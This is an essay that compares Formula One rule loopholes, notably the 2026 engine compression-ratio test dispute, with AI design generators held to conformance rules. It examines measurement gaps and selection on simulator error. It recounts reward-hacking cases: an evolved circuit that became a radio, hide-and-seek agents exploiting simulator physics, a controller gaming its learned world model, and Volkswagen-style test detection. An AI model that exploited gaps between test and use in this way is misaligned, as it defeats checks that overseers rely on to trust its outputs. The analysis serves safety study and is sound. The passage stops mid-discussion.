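# How far racing-car loopholes predict what AI design generators will do under conformance rules

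## The comparison and the argument built on it

Formula One and similar racing series let each team design its own car within a written technical rulebook. A governing body (for Formula One, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile, or FIA) sets limits on weight, dimensions, materials, engines and bodywork. Officials then weigh, measure and sometimes dismantle the cars to check compliance, an inspection called scrutineering. The limits are meant to keep drivers alive and the racing close, among other purposes that no list of dimensions fully captures. Teams regularly find designs that satisfy the wording of the rules but not their purpose, and the governing body then amends the rules, usually between seasons but sometimes during one. The 2026 dispute over the compression ratio of Formula One engines is a recent case.

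The comparison is with design generators, which are AI systems that propose engineering designs. Developers train or select a generator according to how well its designs score. Suppose they also hold it to conformance rules, written requirements that a design must meet before anyone accepts it, such as a permitted shape, part, material or limit. These rules are meant to keep designs conventional enough for a human engineer to inspect. People who follow racing may worry that a generator searching for high scores under detailed rules could well do what clever racing engineers keep doing, which is to produce designs that pass every check but defeat the point of the rule.

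### Why restrict a generator at all

One reason is that reviewers miss hazards in things they have never seen before. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator to build in a garage. The generator works as intended, and the plans spread online. The design can also easily be turned into a bomb, which the model would have confirmed if anyone had thought to ask. Reviewers had no list of known hazards to start from, as they would have had for a petrol generator after a century of accidents.

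More testing does not obviously fix this. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes a program that multiplies integers by looking up answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. It passes 120 tests, but the tests don't show that it will get any other multiplication right. People trust a pocket calculator because tests confirm a theory of how it works that is short enough to reason with. The same goes for a steam locomotive, whose safety case can leave out streets, fields and beaches because the locomotive stays on its rails. Worden is writing about neural networks rather than the objects they might design, but the reasoning carries over fairly directly. Reviewers can rely on a well-tested theory for a conventional pressure vessel, but for a strange one they have only the tests they happened to think of. A conformance rule acts as a veto on a generator's output, and Worden holds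 that a safety argument for a neural network has to rest on some outer device with that power.

The other reason concerns generators that their makers have deliberately kept ignorant of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the original proposal in *Behaviorist genie*, an article on Arbital, a site for explanatory essays. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and a behaviorist genie may not model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. The restriction is meant as a safeguard because a system with a good model of its programmers can manipulate them, and a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself suffer. Yudkowsky bet that an AI without such models could still be good enough with material objects and technology to change the world. But he called the restriction very severe,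 because it blocks several obvious ways of teaching the system what people value. A commenter on the article doubted that anyone would accept so large a loss of usefulness for safety's sake, and thought that a system that becomes dangerous only when it starts thinking about people already has something deeply wrong with it.

Kumar and Garrabrant, two researchers affiliated with MIRI, gave the idea a more practical defence in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their example is an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city and produces plans that look good to reviewers. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the reviewers cannot easily tell whether the plans are good or just suit them. Their approval is better evidence that the plans are good if the AI has learned only about transit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge of a subject fairly well,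 but less well once candidates study past papers.

The same two authors acknowledge a drawback to this ignorance, though: explicit specifications usually leave out things that people care about, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill in the omissions without modelling people. Worden starts from the opposite side and reaches a compatible conclusion, that a device meant to veto harmful outputs needs a model of both the physical world and the human social world, because the unforeseen harms of AI fall on the second as much as on the first. A generator that does not model human lungs will select a coating that gives off toxic vapour whenever that coating scores best, unless the requirements cover vapour.

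Conventionality is supposed to make up for what the generator does not know. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* introduces the idea with a learner who is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest category that fits is the odd numbers, but it also includes −1 and 9 to the power 999, which are not much like the examples. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" also fits and includes far fewer numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" includes nothing new, so it is useless for making anything. The goal is a boundary that is both simple and narrow.

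The engineering example is an AI that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat but does not know what poison is. If it is shown a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and marked as bad, it may learn to avoid only botulinum, and would need separate examples for ricin and radioactive iodine. A system that stays close to the ordinary burritos it has already seen avoids all of these without anyone having to list them. The same preference applies to methods. A conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them instead of building nanomachinery to assemble a burrito. If the unusual method is better in some other way, the planner flags that step for a person to check.

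Later writing keeps the preference and adds to it. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a forum repost of design principles from Yudkowsky's fiction, recommends solving a problem with an ordinary banana, if one will do, rather than a banana engineered for the purpose. It also says that solutions should have reasonably short descriptions in the operators' own concepts, so that people can inspect them, and that the system should keep its fields of knowledge apart. For example, it should not reason about its operators while working out how to build a molecular manipulator. The repost sensibly warns against asking for the least surprising solution, because an extreme of ordinariness may be weird in some other respect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper proposing an AI that explains the world without acting in it, still lists narrow knowledge of a single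 domain as one way to make a system less capable of harm.

These proposals mostly put the restriction inside the AI, in how it learns categories or makes plans. With a conformance rule, someone instead writes the boundary down and checks finished designs against it, which is where the resemblance to racing begins. Loopholes are a concern for internal restrictions too. Yudkowsky wrote that a conservatism constraint must have no loopholes if very powerful optimisation pushes against it, and that even a narrow, simple concept might contain a few dangerous instances that a strong enough search could pick out.

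### Loopholes, concealed breaches and innovations

The everyday meaning of "loophole" is too broad. For example, a hypothetical rule requires the steel wall of a small compressed-air tank to be at least 4 millimetres thick at six marked points. Its purpose is to keep the tanks from bursting.

A generator proposes a tank that is 4 millimetres thick at the six points and 1.5 millimetres thick everywhere else. This is a loophole, a design that satisfies the written rule and its checks but defeats the rule's purpose. Another tank is only 3 millimetres thick at one marked point, with a filler behind the steel that an ultrasonic gauge reads as more steel. This is a concealed breach, because it breaks the written rule even though the gauge doesn't detect it. Ordinary innovation, which nobody should want to stop, would keep the full 4 millimetres throughout and reshape the ends of the tank to spread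 stress more evenly, so that the tank holds more air for the same weight.

Preventing the tank with thin walls between the marks requires rewriting the rule, while catching the filler requires only a better inspection, perhaps sawing a few tanks in half. These definitions don't depend on what the designer knew or meant, so they can be used to classify a generator's output without first settling whether the generator understands anything.

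Identifying a loophole depends on knowing the rule's purpose, which is less clear in racing than it is for air tanks. The team that built a clever wing sees it as an innovation, while a team that finished behind sees it as a loophole. If the purpose of conformance rules is to let people inspect the design, then a tank built wholly from approved parts is a loophole when no reviewer can follow their arrangement, even if the tank would never burst.

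### Schneier's argument

In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), written for the Belfer Center at Harvard's Kennedy School, the security technologist Bruce Schneier made an argument that covers both car designers and AI systems. He defined a hack as a clever, unintended exploitation of a system that subverts its rules or norms at the expense of some other part of the system, and also as "something that a system allows, but that is unintended and unanticipated by its designers". He wrote that "Hacking is not cheating" and distinguished hacks from innovations, but conceded that his definition is subjective. A hack so defined is nearly a loophole, though Schneier uses the term more loosely than he defines it, since he also counts the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax, which was a crime.

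Schneier discusses Formula One in one sentence, calling the sport "full of hacks" because teams find modifications that the rulebook does not specifically prohibit but that subvert its intent. He names no car or rule. He lists the sport alongside card counting, frequent-flier schemes and the curved hockey stick to show that people exploit rules of every kind. It is a fair illustration of that point, but not a study of racing.

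The argument starts from the fact that people never state a goal completely. Other people fill the gaps with context and goodwill, so someone sent to fetch a coffee does not buy a plantation or snatch a cup from a stranger. An AI that optimises the stated goal lacks that background, so it will sometimes score well in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Of the cases Schneier lists, the closest to a design generator is a simulation in which creatures could alter their own bodies. The designers wanted the creatures to run to a distant finish line, but the AI made a creature tall enough to fall across it.

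Schneier then argues that computers change the speed, scale and scope of rule exploitation. A search that takes people months or years might take a machine hours or seconds. Software can also repeat a trick with almost no extra effort; DoNotPay, an automated service for contesting parking tickets, had already helped to overturn hundreds of thousands of them. The scope grows because AI systems were coming to influence bail, loans, hiring and much else, so an exploit in one of them affects more of people's lives. The institutions that repair rules still work at human speed, and no tax authority can close thousands of new loopholes at once. But the same search can examine a draft rule before it takes effect, and he expected defence to win in the long run, after a dangerous transition in which the old rules remain vulnerable.

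*Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity* (Schneier, 2021), a shorter version for *Wired*, relies on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test and changed how the engine ran during it. This was a concealed breach of the rules rather than a loophole. Schneier argues that an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might arrive at the same software without knowing that it was cheating. The case is good evidence that such a solution existed, but because humans found it, the case does not show whether a machine would.

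Schneier also wrote that before an AI can exploit rules, somebody must formalise them so that a computer can process them, give the AI a goal, and supply feedback on how well it is doing. He therefore expected finance to go first. In the Belfer Center report, he called an AI-invented sports trick like the curved hockey stick "still science fiction", because inventing one would require an understanding of players' bodies and the aerodynamics of stick and puck. So in April 2021, although he had compared AI to Formula One teams, he did not expect it to do soon what they do. That forecast deserves little weight now, because AI systems were far weaker then. His conditions remain more relevant, and a design generator under conformance rules meets them almost by definition. A simulator scores each design, and a checker, which is a program or model, decides whether the design meets the rules. People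 who formalise a rulebook so that a machine can apply it also help create the conditions under which Schneier expected AI to exploit rules.

### Three inferences

Readers can easily infer any of three claims about generators from the fact that racing teams exploit loopholes, but evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the conformance rules will have loopholes. Racing supports this fairly well, because the people who write its rulebooks know cars intimately, have decades of practice and badly want to leave no gaps, yet they still leave some. Schneier's appeal to Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds little, because the theorem concerns formal systems of arithmetic and he offers the extension to rules in general only as a belief. One direct way to test a particular rulebook is to have capable people or machines try to produce a conforming design that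 defeats the rules' purpose. Such a design would prove that a loophole exists, though one may exist even if they fail to find it. The claim can also be false. A rule that permits only twelve brackets from a catalogue may have hardly any loopholes, but a generator limited to those brackets would not be very useful.

Whether a generator will find the loopholes depends on its search, and has to be tested with experiments on generators. The search has to reach a design that exploits a loophole, and that design has to score better than designs that respect the rule's purpose, or at least well enough for the search to stop there. Racing is a poor guide to this because its engineers know what a rule is for and look for gaps in it, whereas a generator may find a gap without any representation of the rule's purpose. The outcome also depends on how developers use the checker. Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish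 optimisation inside a system from the weaker pressure that arises when people reject its finished output and then debug the system. By the same reasoning, a generator that trains on the checker's verdict is under pressure to satisfy the checker at every step. If people consult the checker only at the end, the pressure is weaker, though repeated rounds of rejection and repair still favour designs that pass by exploiting a loophole.

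The boldest claim is that loopholes in generated designs will be as frequent, as easy to notice and as easy to repair as they are in racing. Supporting it would require counting how many accepted designs in both settings were loopholes, and measuring how long each went unnoticed and how long each repair held. Schneier's argument weakens the claim, because speed, scale and scope are reasons to expect loopholes found by machines to be different. The racing record is also a biased sample, since lists of famous loopholes include only those that somebody noticed. People notice them in racing partly because rival teams have good reason to look, and because the officials can impose penalties and will meet the same teams again next season. A design office that leaves a generator running overnight may have none of these safeguards, and could keep accepting tanks with thin walls until one burst.

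## Where the comparison holds: designs fitted to the measurement

The thin-walled tank passes because the inspector gauges six points, while the air inside presses on the whole surface. This is a measurement gap, a difference between the conditions in which someone checks a rule and the conditions in which the design operates. This part of the racing comparison carries over best to design generators, because a gap can shape designs without any cunning on the designer's part. A process that keeps the best-performing design that passes the test will tend toward designs that exploit the gap.

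The 2026 dispute over Formula One engines is a convenient case because the original rule was only two sentences long and the quantities are simple enough to work out by hand.

### The 16:1 dispute

An engine's compression ratio is the volume inside a cylinder when the piston is at the bottom of its stroke divided by the volume when the piston is at the top. A higher ratio gets more work out of the same fuel. For 2026 the FIA lowered the maximum from 18:1 to 16:1. According to Autosport's *FIA's engine compromise*, the FIA lowered the limit to make the engine rules more accessible to new manufacturers and the engines easier to run on fully sustainable fuels.

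The original wording is in Article C5.4.3 of the October 2025 edition of the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Technical Regulations* (2025). The article capped every cylinder's geometric compression ratio, which depends only on volumes, at 16.0. It referred readers to a separate document for the measuring procedure, "executed at ambient temperature". An engine is much hotter than that during a race, and metal parts expand as they warm up, so the ratio on the track can differ from the one measured at inspection.

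The FIA knew this, and in December 2025 it told the website PlanetF1 that heat could change the parts' dimensions but that the rules did not require anyone to measure a hot engine (*F1 2026 engine ‘loophole’ claims*). It had kept the same measuring procedure when it lowered the limit from 18:1 to 16:1, so the gap existed before the dispute. A gap matters only when designers want to exceed the limit, and the lower limit gave them more reason to.

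theScore's *FIA revises engine rules amid Mercedes compression ratio saga* reported that some rival teams had suggested that components in Mercedes' engine behaved differently once they heated up. Mercedes said the engine was fully legal. Accounts of the supposed trick vary. Autosport mentioned expansion of the piston and the connecting rod, the bar that joins the piston to the crankshaft, and noted that these parts are now often 3D-printed in many layers. It also thought the real excess was much smaller than a return to 18:1.

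Coch wrote in *FIA closes compression ratio loophole with F1 2026 rule change* that Mercedes had never explicitly denied the claim and that nobody had conclusively proved it. When the new test arrived in June, Larkam (2026) still called the loophole "suspected" in *Mercedes F1 engine loophole trick banned at Monaco GP*. There is good evidence that a measurement gap existed and that competitors thought it worth fighting over, but much weaker evidence that anyone exploited it.

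Whether such an engine would have been legal depended on which article one started from. The rivals could cite Article C1.5, under which cars must comply with the regulations "in their entirety at all times during a Competition". They could then argue that 16.0 is a limit on the cylinder itself, that the ambient procedure is only how officials measure the ratio, and that an engine reaching 16.4 on the track is a concealed breach. Mercedes could cite the words about ambient temperature and argue that the ratio is defined as the number the procedure yields. An engine with a cold ratio of 16.0 would then comply at all times, including at full speed, and would be using a loophole.

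The second reading seems slightly stronger, because "at all times" specifies when a limit applies, not how to define the quantity. A general provision in the April 2026 edition of the FIA's *2026 Formula 1 Technical Regulations* (2026) treats every number in the engine article as a static value at ambient temperature unless the text states otherwise. But the question isn't settled. Nikolas Tombazis, the FIA's single-seater director, told Autosport that holding the ratio at 16:1 had been a core objective since the FIA discussed the rules with manufacturers in 2022. He also said that the written rule left ways of running higher, which is close to an admission by the FIA that its own rule had a loophole.

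The FIA did not at first seem to see a need for change, even after its technical experts met on 22 January. It then worked with the manufacturers on a method for calculating how the ratio changes between ambient and operating temperature, and put an amendment to an electronic vote. The amendment needed the support of the FIA, Formula One Management and four of the five engine manufacturers. The original proposal would have introduced a hot test on 1 August. The version that passed unanimously moved the start to 1 June, and the calendar then had seven races before that date.

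Manufacturers had to submit their engines for approval by 1 March. Autosport noted that the rules still allowed them to adapt an engine to the new procedure, though any changes would count against their budget cap. A manufacturer whose engine's ratio rose with heat could therefore either build for the June test from the start or pay for mid-season alterations.

### A tenth of a millimetre

Write $V_s$ for the volume that the piston sweeps in one stroke and $V_c$ for the clearance volume, the space that remains above the piston at the top. The compression ratio is

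$$r = \frac{V_s + V_c}{V_c}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V_c = \frac{V_s}{r-1}.$$

The FIA sets the engine's capacity at 1,600 cubic centimetres (with a tolerance of 10 below and none above), split equally among six cylinders, each 80 millimetres in diameter. Each cylinder therefore has a swept volume of about 266.7 cubic centimetres and a cross-section of about 50.3 square centimetres. Dividing a reduction in clearance volume by the cross-section gives how much closer to the top the piston would have to sit.

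| Compression ratio | Clearance volume (cc) | Volume removed from the 16:1 chamber (cc) | Equivalent height (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 | 17.78 | – | – |
| 16.5 | 17.20 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 16.7 | 16.99 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 18.0 | 15.69 | 2.09 | 0.42 |

Raising the compression ratio from 16 to 16.5 takes about a tenth of a millimetre. Thermal expansion can produce a change of about that size. The connecting rod has to be about 120 millimetres long. If it were ordinary steel, which grows by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, warming it from 20 to 130 °C would lengthen it by about 0.16 millimetres.

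The rest of the engine grows too, however. The top of the cylinder block must be at least 168 millimetres from the crankshaft. Over the same 110 degrees, an aluminium block would grow by about 0.43 millimetres along that length, while steel parts adding up to the same length would grow by only about 0.22 millimetres. The top of the cylinder would move away from the piston and the ratio would fall, which fits Autosport's remark that the ratio normally drops slightly as an engine warms up. Real engines have mixed materials and uneven temperatures, so these sums give only the scale. Still, the allegation is physically unremarkable, because a designer who chooses materials and shapes with care could plausibly shift the hot ratio by a few tenths in either direction.

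The engine would gain a small amount of power. In the idealised petrol-engine cycle, efficiency is $1 - r^{-0.4}$, where $r$ is the compression ratio, which comes to 67.0 per cent at 16:1 and 67.4 per cent at 16.5:1. The FIA also limits the flow of fuel energy to 3,000 megajoules an hour, or about 833 kilowatts, so at full throttle a manufacturer can get more power only through efficiency. In the ideal cycle, raising the ratio from 16:1 to 16.5:1 adds a little over 3 kilowatts. A real engine is less efficient and would probably gain less. Toto Wolff, who runs the Mercedes team and so had an interest in the matter, called the affair "a storm in a teacup". These figures give his view some support, at least for an excess of this size.

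### Cold, hot or both

From 1 June to the end of 2026, no cylinder may have a compression ratio above 16.0, whether measured at ambient temperature or with the engine at 130 °C. RACER's *FIA to revise compression ratio tests from June* (2026) reported that the manufacturers had agreed to keep only the hot measurement for 2027. The April edition of the rules already contained the approved wording.

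A hot-only test could create the opposite loophole. Suppose that a conventional engine's compression ratio falls by 0.2 between ambient temperature and 130 °C. Under the old cold test, its manufacturer builds it to 16.0 and races it at 15.8. Under a hot-only test, the manufacturer can make the combustion chamber slightly smaller, so that the engine measures 16.0 hot and 16.2 cold, when nobody checks it. Wolff thought that his rivals wanted this, and he welcomed the double test for 2026 because it ruled out engines that exceeded the limit either hot or cold. Coch concluded that the 2027 rule would bring the grey area back the other way round.

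The two gaps are not equally useful to a team, though. Cars race with hot engines, so a ratio of 16.2 in a cold engine gains very little unless the team can race with the relevant parts well below 130 degrees. A hot-only test mainly lets the conventional manufacturer recover the 0.2 that it used to lose on the track, which raises its running ratio to 16.0, the ceiling the rule-makers intended. A rule-maker who can use only one test should run it near the conditions in which performance counts. Some gap will remain in other conditions, but designers have little reason to exploit it.

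A stationary engine at 130 degrees also differs from a running one, in which the top of a piston gets far hotter than the block around it and connecting rods stretch under load at high speed. The FIA seems to have anticipated this, because it also prohibited any component or arrangement that "is designed or functions to increase" the ratio beyond 16.0 in operating conditions. Without a measurement on the running engine, officials would have to apply that ban by judging parts and drawings. Manufacturers also have some say in how the test works, because each writes its own procedure, following the FIA's instructions and subject to its approval.

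The wording may change again. The technical rules had reached issue 19 by 25 June, up from issue 14 the previous October, according to the FIA's *Regulations* page. F1Technical's *EXPLAINED* reported that the FIA has also ratified a first issue of the 2027 rules.

In November, *Véget érhet a Mercedes kettős égésterének története* (2026), published by the Hungarian site F1VILÁG, relayed Italian press reports that made the June test look less reliable. According to these reports, officials had no instruments for measuring a hot cylinder head without burning themselves, so they measured it after it had cooled. They found nothing abnormal, and an approved tolerance would have let an engine at 16.7:1 pass anyway. From 2027, a sensor in the combustion chamber would supposedly track the ratio in real time. F1VILÁG noted that the news was not official, and the reports remain unconfirmed.

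If they are accurate, the hot test was in practice a second cold test, and its clean results are weak evidence of how the engines ran. The tolerance is a little hard to reconcile with the published rules, in which the FIA treats every limit as exact regardless of how many decimals it prints. A measuring procedure could, however, have its own allowance for error.

A sensor on a running engine would narrow the gap more than any test in a garage. The FIA already uses continuous measurement elsewhere. The pressure of the air entering the engine must stay below 4.8 bar at all times, and all combustion air must pass through two sealed devices that measure it. But designers can then try to influence the sensor, and a meter that reads low at some temperatures creates a measurement gap of its own. In the same rulebook, the FIA forbids any device or procedure intended to change the temperature of the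 fuel flow meter, and any installation contrived to alter the signal of a sensor that it uses to check compliance.

In at least one place, the FIA openly accepts a gap between a rule and its test. Bodywork must be rigid and immobile, but no real material is perfectly rigid, so a part that passes the FIA's deflection test counts as compliant for the deflection tested, and the team doesn't have to make it any stiffer. The test has become the rule for purely practical reasons. The same would happen with many conformance rules for machine-generated designs, because a checker can compute whether a part bends less than 2 millimetres under a given load, but not whether it is "strong enough".

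### The same problem in symbols

The engine dispute has a general form. Let $d$ be a design, let $m(d,t)$ be the regulated quantity under test conditions, and let $m(d,u)$ be the same quantity in use. The rule's authors want $m(d,u)$ to stay at or below a limit $L$. What they check is $m(d,t)$. A designer, human or otherwise, therefore faces the problem

$$\max_d \; P(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(d,t) \le L,$$

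where $P(d)$ is performance in use. Define the size of the gap for a given design as $g(d) = m(d,u) - m(d,t)$. Now suppose that performance rises steadily with the regulated quantity, at a rate $a$, and that $q(d)$ stands for everything else that makes the design good:

$$P(d) = a\,m(d,u) + q(d) = a\,m(d,t) + a\,g(d) + q(d).$$

If the limit is tight, all serious candidates sit at it, so the term $a\,m(d,t)$ is the same for all of them and they compete only on $a\,g(d) + q(d)$. Selection then rewards a larger gap just as it rewards better engineering, and it favours a design with worse engineering whenever its larger gap more than makes up for the loss.

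Four imaginary engines illustrate this. Each has a score for everything except compression. Its performance is that score plus one for each tenth of a point its hot compression ratio is above 16.0, or minus one for each tenth below.

| Engine | Cold ratio | Hot ratio | Other qualities | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.0 | 15.8 | 50 | 48 |
| B | 16.0 | 16.0 | 49 | 49 |
| C | 16.0 | 16.4 | 47 | 51 |
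| D | 16.2 | 16.0 | 50 | 50 |

With a cold test, A, B and C pass and C wins, although it is the worst of the four in every respect except the one the rule was supposed to hold constant. With both tests, only A and B pass, and B wins. With a hot test, A, B and D pass, and D wins. D is A with a slightly smaller combustion chamber. The four designs are the same in all three cases, so the different winners result only from the choice of test.

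None of this requires anyone to know why C is fast. An engineer at Mercedes would know, but a process that built engines at random, tested them cold, raced them and kept the fastest would also end up with C. It doesn't require concealment either. Unlike the Volkswagen software, a part that expands with heat does not have to recognise a test. It responds to heat the same way in an inspection as in a race, and the inspectors measure it when it is cold.

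The derivation also shows when a measurement gap is harmless. If every available design has the same gap, selection can't favor designs with larger ones. If exceeding the limit in use brings no benefit, $a$ is zero and the gap term drops out. Designers who don't want to approach the limit will also ignore the gap. To identify vulnerable conformance rules, a reviewer can ask whether a design would score better by breaking each rule in use, and whether the gap between test and use differs across designs.

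### A generator in the same position

A hypothetical conformance rule for room heaters requires the outer casing to be no hotter than 60 °C ten minutes after the heater is switched on. A design generator scored on heat output per unit of cost produces some candidates with a layer of wax behind the casing. Wax absorbs a lot of heat while it melts, so the casing stays below 60 °C until all the wax is liquid, perhaps after fifteen minutes, and then climbs to 75 °C. Heaters with wax can pass with a stronger element, so they outscore heaters without wax.

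This is the same kind of case as engine C. If the simulation stops at ten minutes, the generator has no data about the fifteenth minute. A human engineer who submitted this heater would probably have noticed what the wax was doing, and would then have had to decide whether to mention it.

That difference limits which patches carry over from racing. The FIA often writes rules about purpose. It forbids procedures "the purpose of which" is to change a meter's temperature, or discrepancies in bodywork "contrived" to create a special aerodynamic effect. Officials can ask a team what a part is for, and can disbelieve the answer. When a search has kept a part, there may be no useful answer beyond the fact that designs with the part scored better. The words "or functions to" in the new compression rule carry over much more easily, because they concern what a part does. For the heater, an equivalent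 rule would require the casing to stay below 60 degrees for as long as the heater runs, and the test would simulate several hours.

Design generators also face a problem that racing mostly lacks, which is error in the score itself. A racing team's final score comes from a real track, so when engine C wins, it really is faster. A design generator's score usually comes from a simulator or a learned model that predicts performance. The simulated score is $S(d) = P(d) + e(d)$, where $P(d)$ is the design's real performance and $e(d)$ is the simulator's error for that design. Selection on $S$ favours a large positive error, just as selection under the cold test favours a large gap. The generator can then pass the checks and win on the score with a design that performs badly, which is reward hacking even if the design breaks no rule.

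An unbiased simulator does not prevent this. Suppose five tank designs would all burst at 40 bar, and a model predicts 37, 39, 40, 41 and 43. Its errors average to zero, but anyone who picks the design with the highest prediction gets the one the model overestimates by 3 bar. The overestimate generally grows with the number of candidates.

### Machines that fitted the test environment

Researchers have seen both kinds of gap in practice. The best-known physical example comes from Jon Bird and Paul Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002). They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones, to connect transistors on a real circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating signal. Some of the circuits that scored well instead picked up radio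 signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the tracks on the board as an aerial.

The circuit was tested in a laboratory where computers supplied a signal for it to amplify. Its output was a real oscillation, so the score was accurate there, but the circuit would have had nothing to amplify in a room without a suitable source. Bird and Layzell had not forbidden it to use an outside signal, because it had not occurred to anyone that it could. This is perhaps the closest machine counterpart to an engine that meets a limit only when cold, and it involved no neural network and no model of the people running the experiment.

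In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters and to lock the ramps in place so that the seekers could not climb in. The seekers then learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves while standing on a box, and the box moved with them. The hiders eventually responded by locking the boxes too.

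The seekers were not dishonest, since the simulator's physics was the only physics they had access to. But their winning strategy would fail on a real robot. It came from a detail of how the agents moved, which fixing the scoring would not have changed, and the scoring already reflected the aim of the game quite well.

Learned simulators are even more exposed, because a model trained on examples can be badly wrong about situations unlike those examples. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured this in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. They then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived, and tested it in the real game.

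With the imitation set to behave almost deterministically, the controller survived there for an average of 2,086 steps out of a maximum of 2,100. In the real game it averaged 193, slightly worse than the 210 achieved by random moves. It had learned to move in a way that kept the imitation monsters from firing. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the imitation more random, the trick stopped working reliably. At the best setting, the controller averaged 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. Adding more randomness than that made the real result worse. The controller that scored higher in the imitation was therefore far weaker in the real game, and nobody could have seen that without running it outside the imitation.

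Engineers face the same difficulty when they use a learned model as a quick substitute for a slow simulation or a physical test. The model learns from designs that have already been evaluated, and an optimiser then searches for the design with the highest predicted score. That design is often a strange one, and the model has little basis for its prediction. Brandon Trabucco and colleagues addressed this in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021), on tasks that included shaping the bodies of simulated robots and choosing superconducting materials. During training, they ran an optimiser against the model and taught the model to predict lower scores for the designs it reached. This made the optimiser less likely to leave the region that the data covered.

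That remedy resembles Arbital's narrow concept boundary in keeping the search near familiar examples, but it does so by predicting low scores for designs far from the data. It could complement conformance rules, though it has the same drawback, since some of those designs may be good.

None of these systems had to satisfy a written conformance rule. The experimenters relied instead on unwritten expectations about signals, boxes and fireballs. The cases are therefore good evidence that selection finds differences between evaluation and use, but only indirect evidence about what happens when engineers write careful rules and test for them. Careful rules would presumably block some of the exploits. For example, requiring the oscillator to work inside a metal box that blocks radio signals would have ruled out the evolved radio.

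### Why the stories give no failure rate

Most of the examples above circulate as anecdotes, but researchers have started to collect them properly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers. The scientists involved gave new first-hand accounts of 16 cases. For the other ten, Dharna, Lu and colleagues drew on interviews, publications and other public descriptions, some of which they clarified with the people concerned. One of the paper's categories covers systems that satisfy the letter of a task without doing what its designers wanted. Another covers systems that break the intended constraints of their training environment, sometimes in ways the developers had thought impossible.

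The collection is more useful than the usual list of amusing failures, partly because its compilers checked the accounts, which in this field tend to become exaggerated as they are retold. They also mostly left out demonstrations staged to see whether a model would misbehave, and concentrated on surprises researchers came across while trying to do something else. A sceptic therefore cannot dismiss the cases as products of tests designed to elicit them. Dharna and colleagues add that recent large general-purpose models have not eliminated these failures and can make some of them worse, so age alone is not a reason to disregard the circuit and the hide-and-seek agents.

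But the collectors chose the cases because they were surprising. Nobody submits an account of an optimiser that produced a sensible bracket, so exploits look more common than they are. Unnoticed exploits are also missing, as they are from lists of racing loopholes, and this makes exploits look rarer than they are. The collection does not show which effect is larger. Dharna and colleagues write that their work demonstrates that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI". That may well be true, but 26 selected cases cannot establish it without a count of the runs they came from, because they fit a rate of one exploit in ten runs as well as one in a hundred thousand.

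The 26 also include successes, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which broke the conventions of Go and helped to win the game, and quantum optics experiments that had looked impossible. The compilers think the same optimisation produces both the discoveries and the exploits. For a design office, strangeness alone is therefore a poor sign of an exploit, because a checker that rejected every surprising design would also reject the good ones.

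Estimating a failure rate would require a different kind of study, in which researchers fix a set of design tasks and conformance rules in advance, run a generator on all of them, and measure every accepted design, or a random sample, under the conditions of use. Ha and Schmidhuber did the last step for one game, so their result gives the size of the effect as well as its direction. For the heaters, this step would mean leaving a random sample of the accepted designs on all afternoon and counting how many casings went above 60 degrees.

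## Limited human search and large machine search

How many heaters overheat in that sample will depend partly on how many designs the generator tried before submitting any. A trick that appears once in 100,000 candidates is unlikely to turn up in a hundred tries, but will turn up about 100 times, on average, in ten million. The number of candidates that a team or machine can generate and evaluate is its search budget. Racing teams have small search budgets, partly because the FIA deliberately limits them.

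### What a racing team can afford to try

The FIA's *Financial Regulations (F1 Teams)* (2026) cap a team's costs at $215 million for a season of up to 24 races, plus $1.8 million for each extra race, with both figures adjusted for inflation. The cap excludes the drivers' pay, the three other highest-paid people, marketing, property and several smaller items, so teams' total budgets are larger. In *What is the F1 cost cap and why has it gone up?*, an explainer on Formula One's website, Barretto put the increase for 2026 at $80 million and gave the cap's aims as closer competition and financial stability. He did not list making loopholes harder to find as an aim, but a team with less money can pay fewer engineers to look for them.

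Aerodynamic testing has separate limits. The year has six testing periods, and the FIA's *Operational Regulations* (2026) set each team's allowance for a period according to its championship position. The champion gets 70 per cent of a baseline figure, and a team that finished tenth or has just joined gets 115 per cent.

| Limit per testing period | Champion | Baseline | Tenth or new team |
|---|---|---|---|
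| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 320 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| Hours of tunnel occupancy | 280 | 400 | 460 |
| New shapes in flow simulation | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Computing for flow simulation (million units) | 4.2 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

RacingNews365 reports that McLaren, the 2025 champion, gets the 224 runs and 1,400 simulations in the first column. The FIA recalculates the allowances halfway through the year. According to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*, Haas gained 32 runs and 200 simulations by falling from sixth place to eighth.

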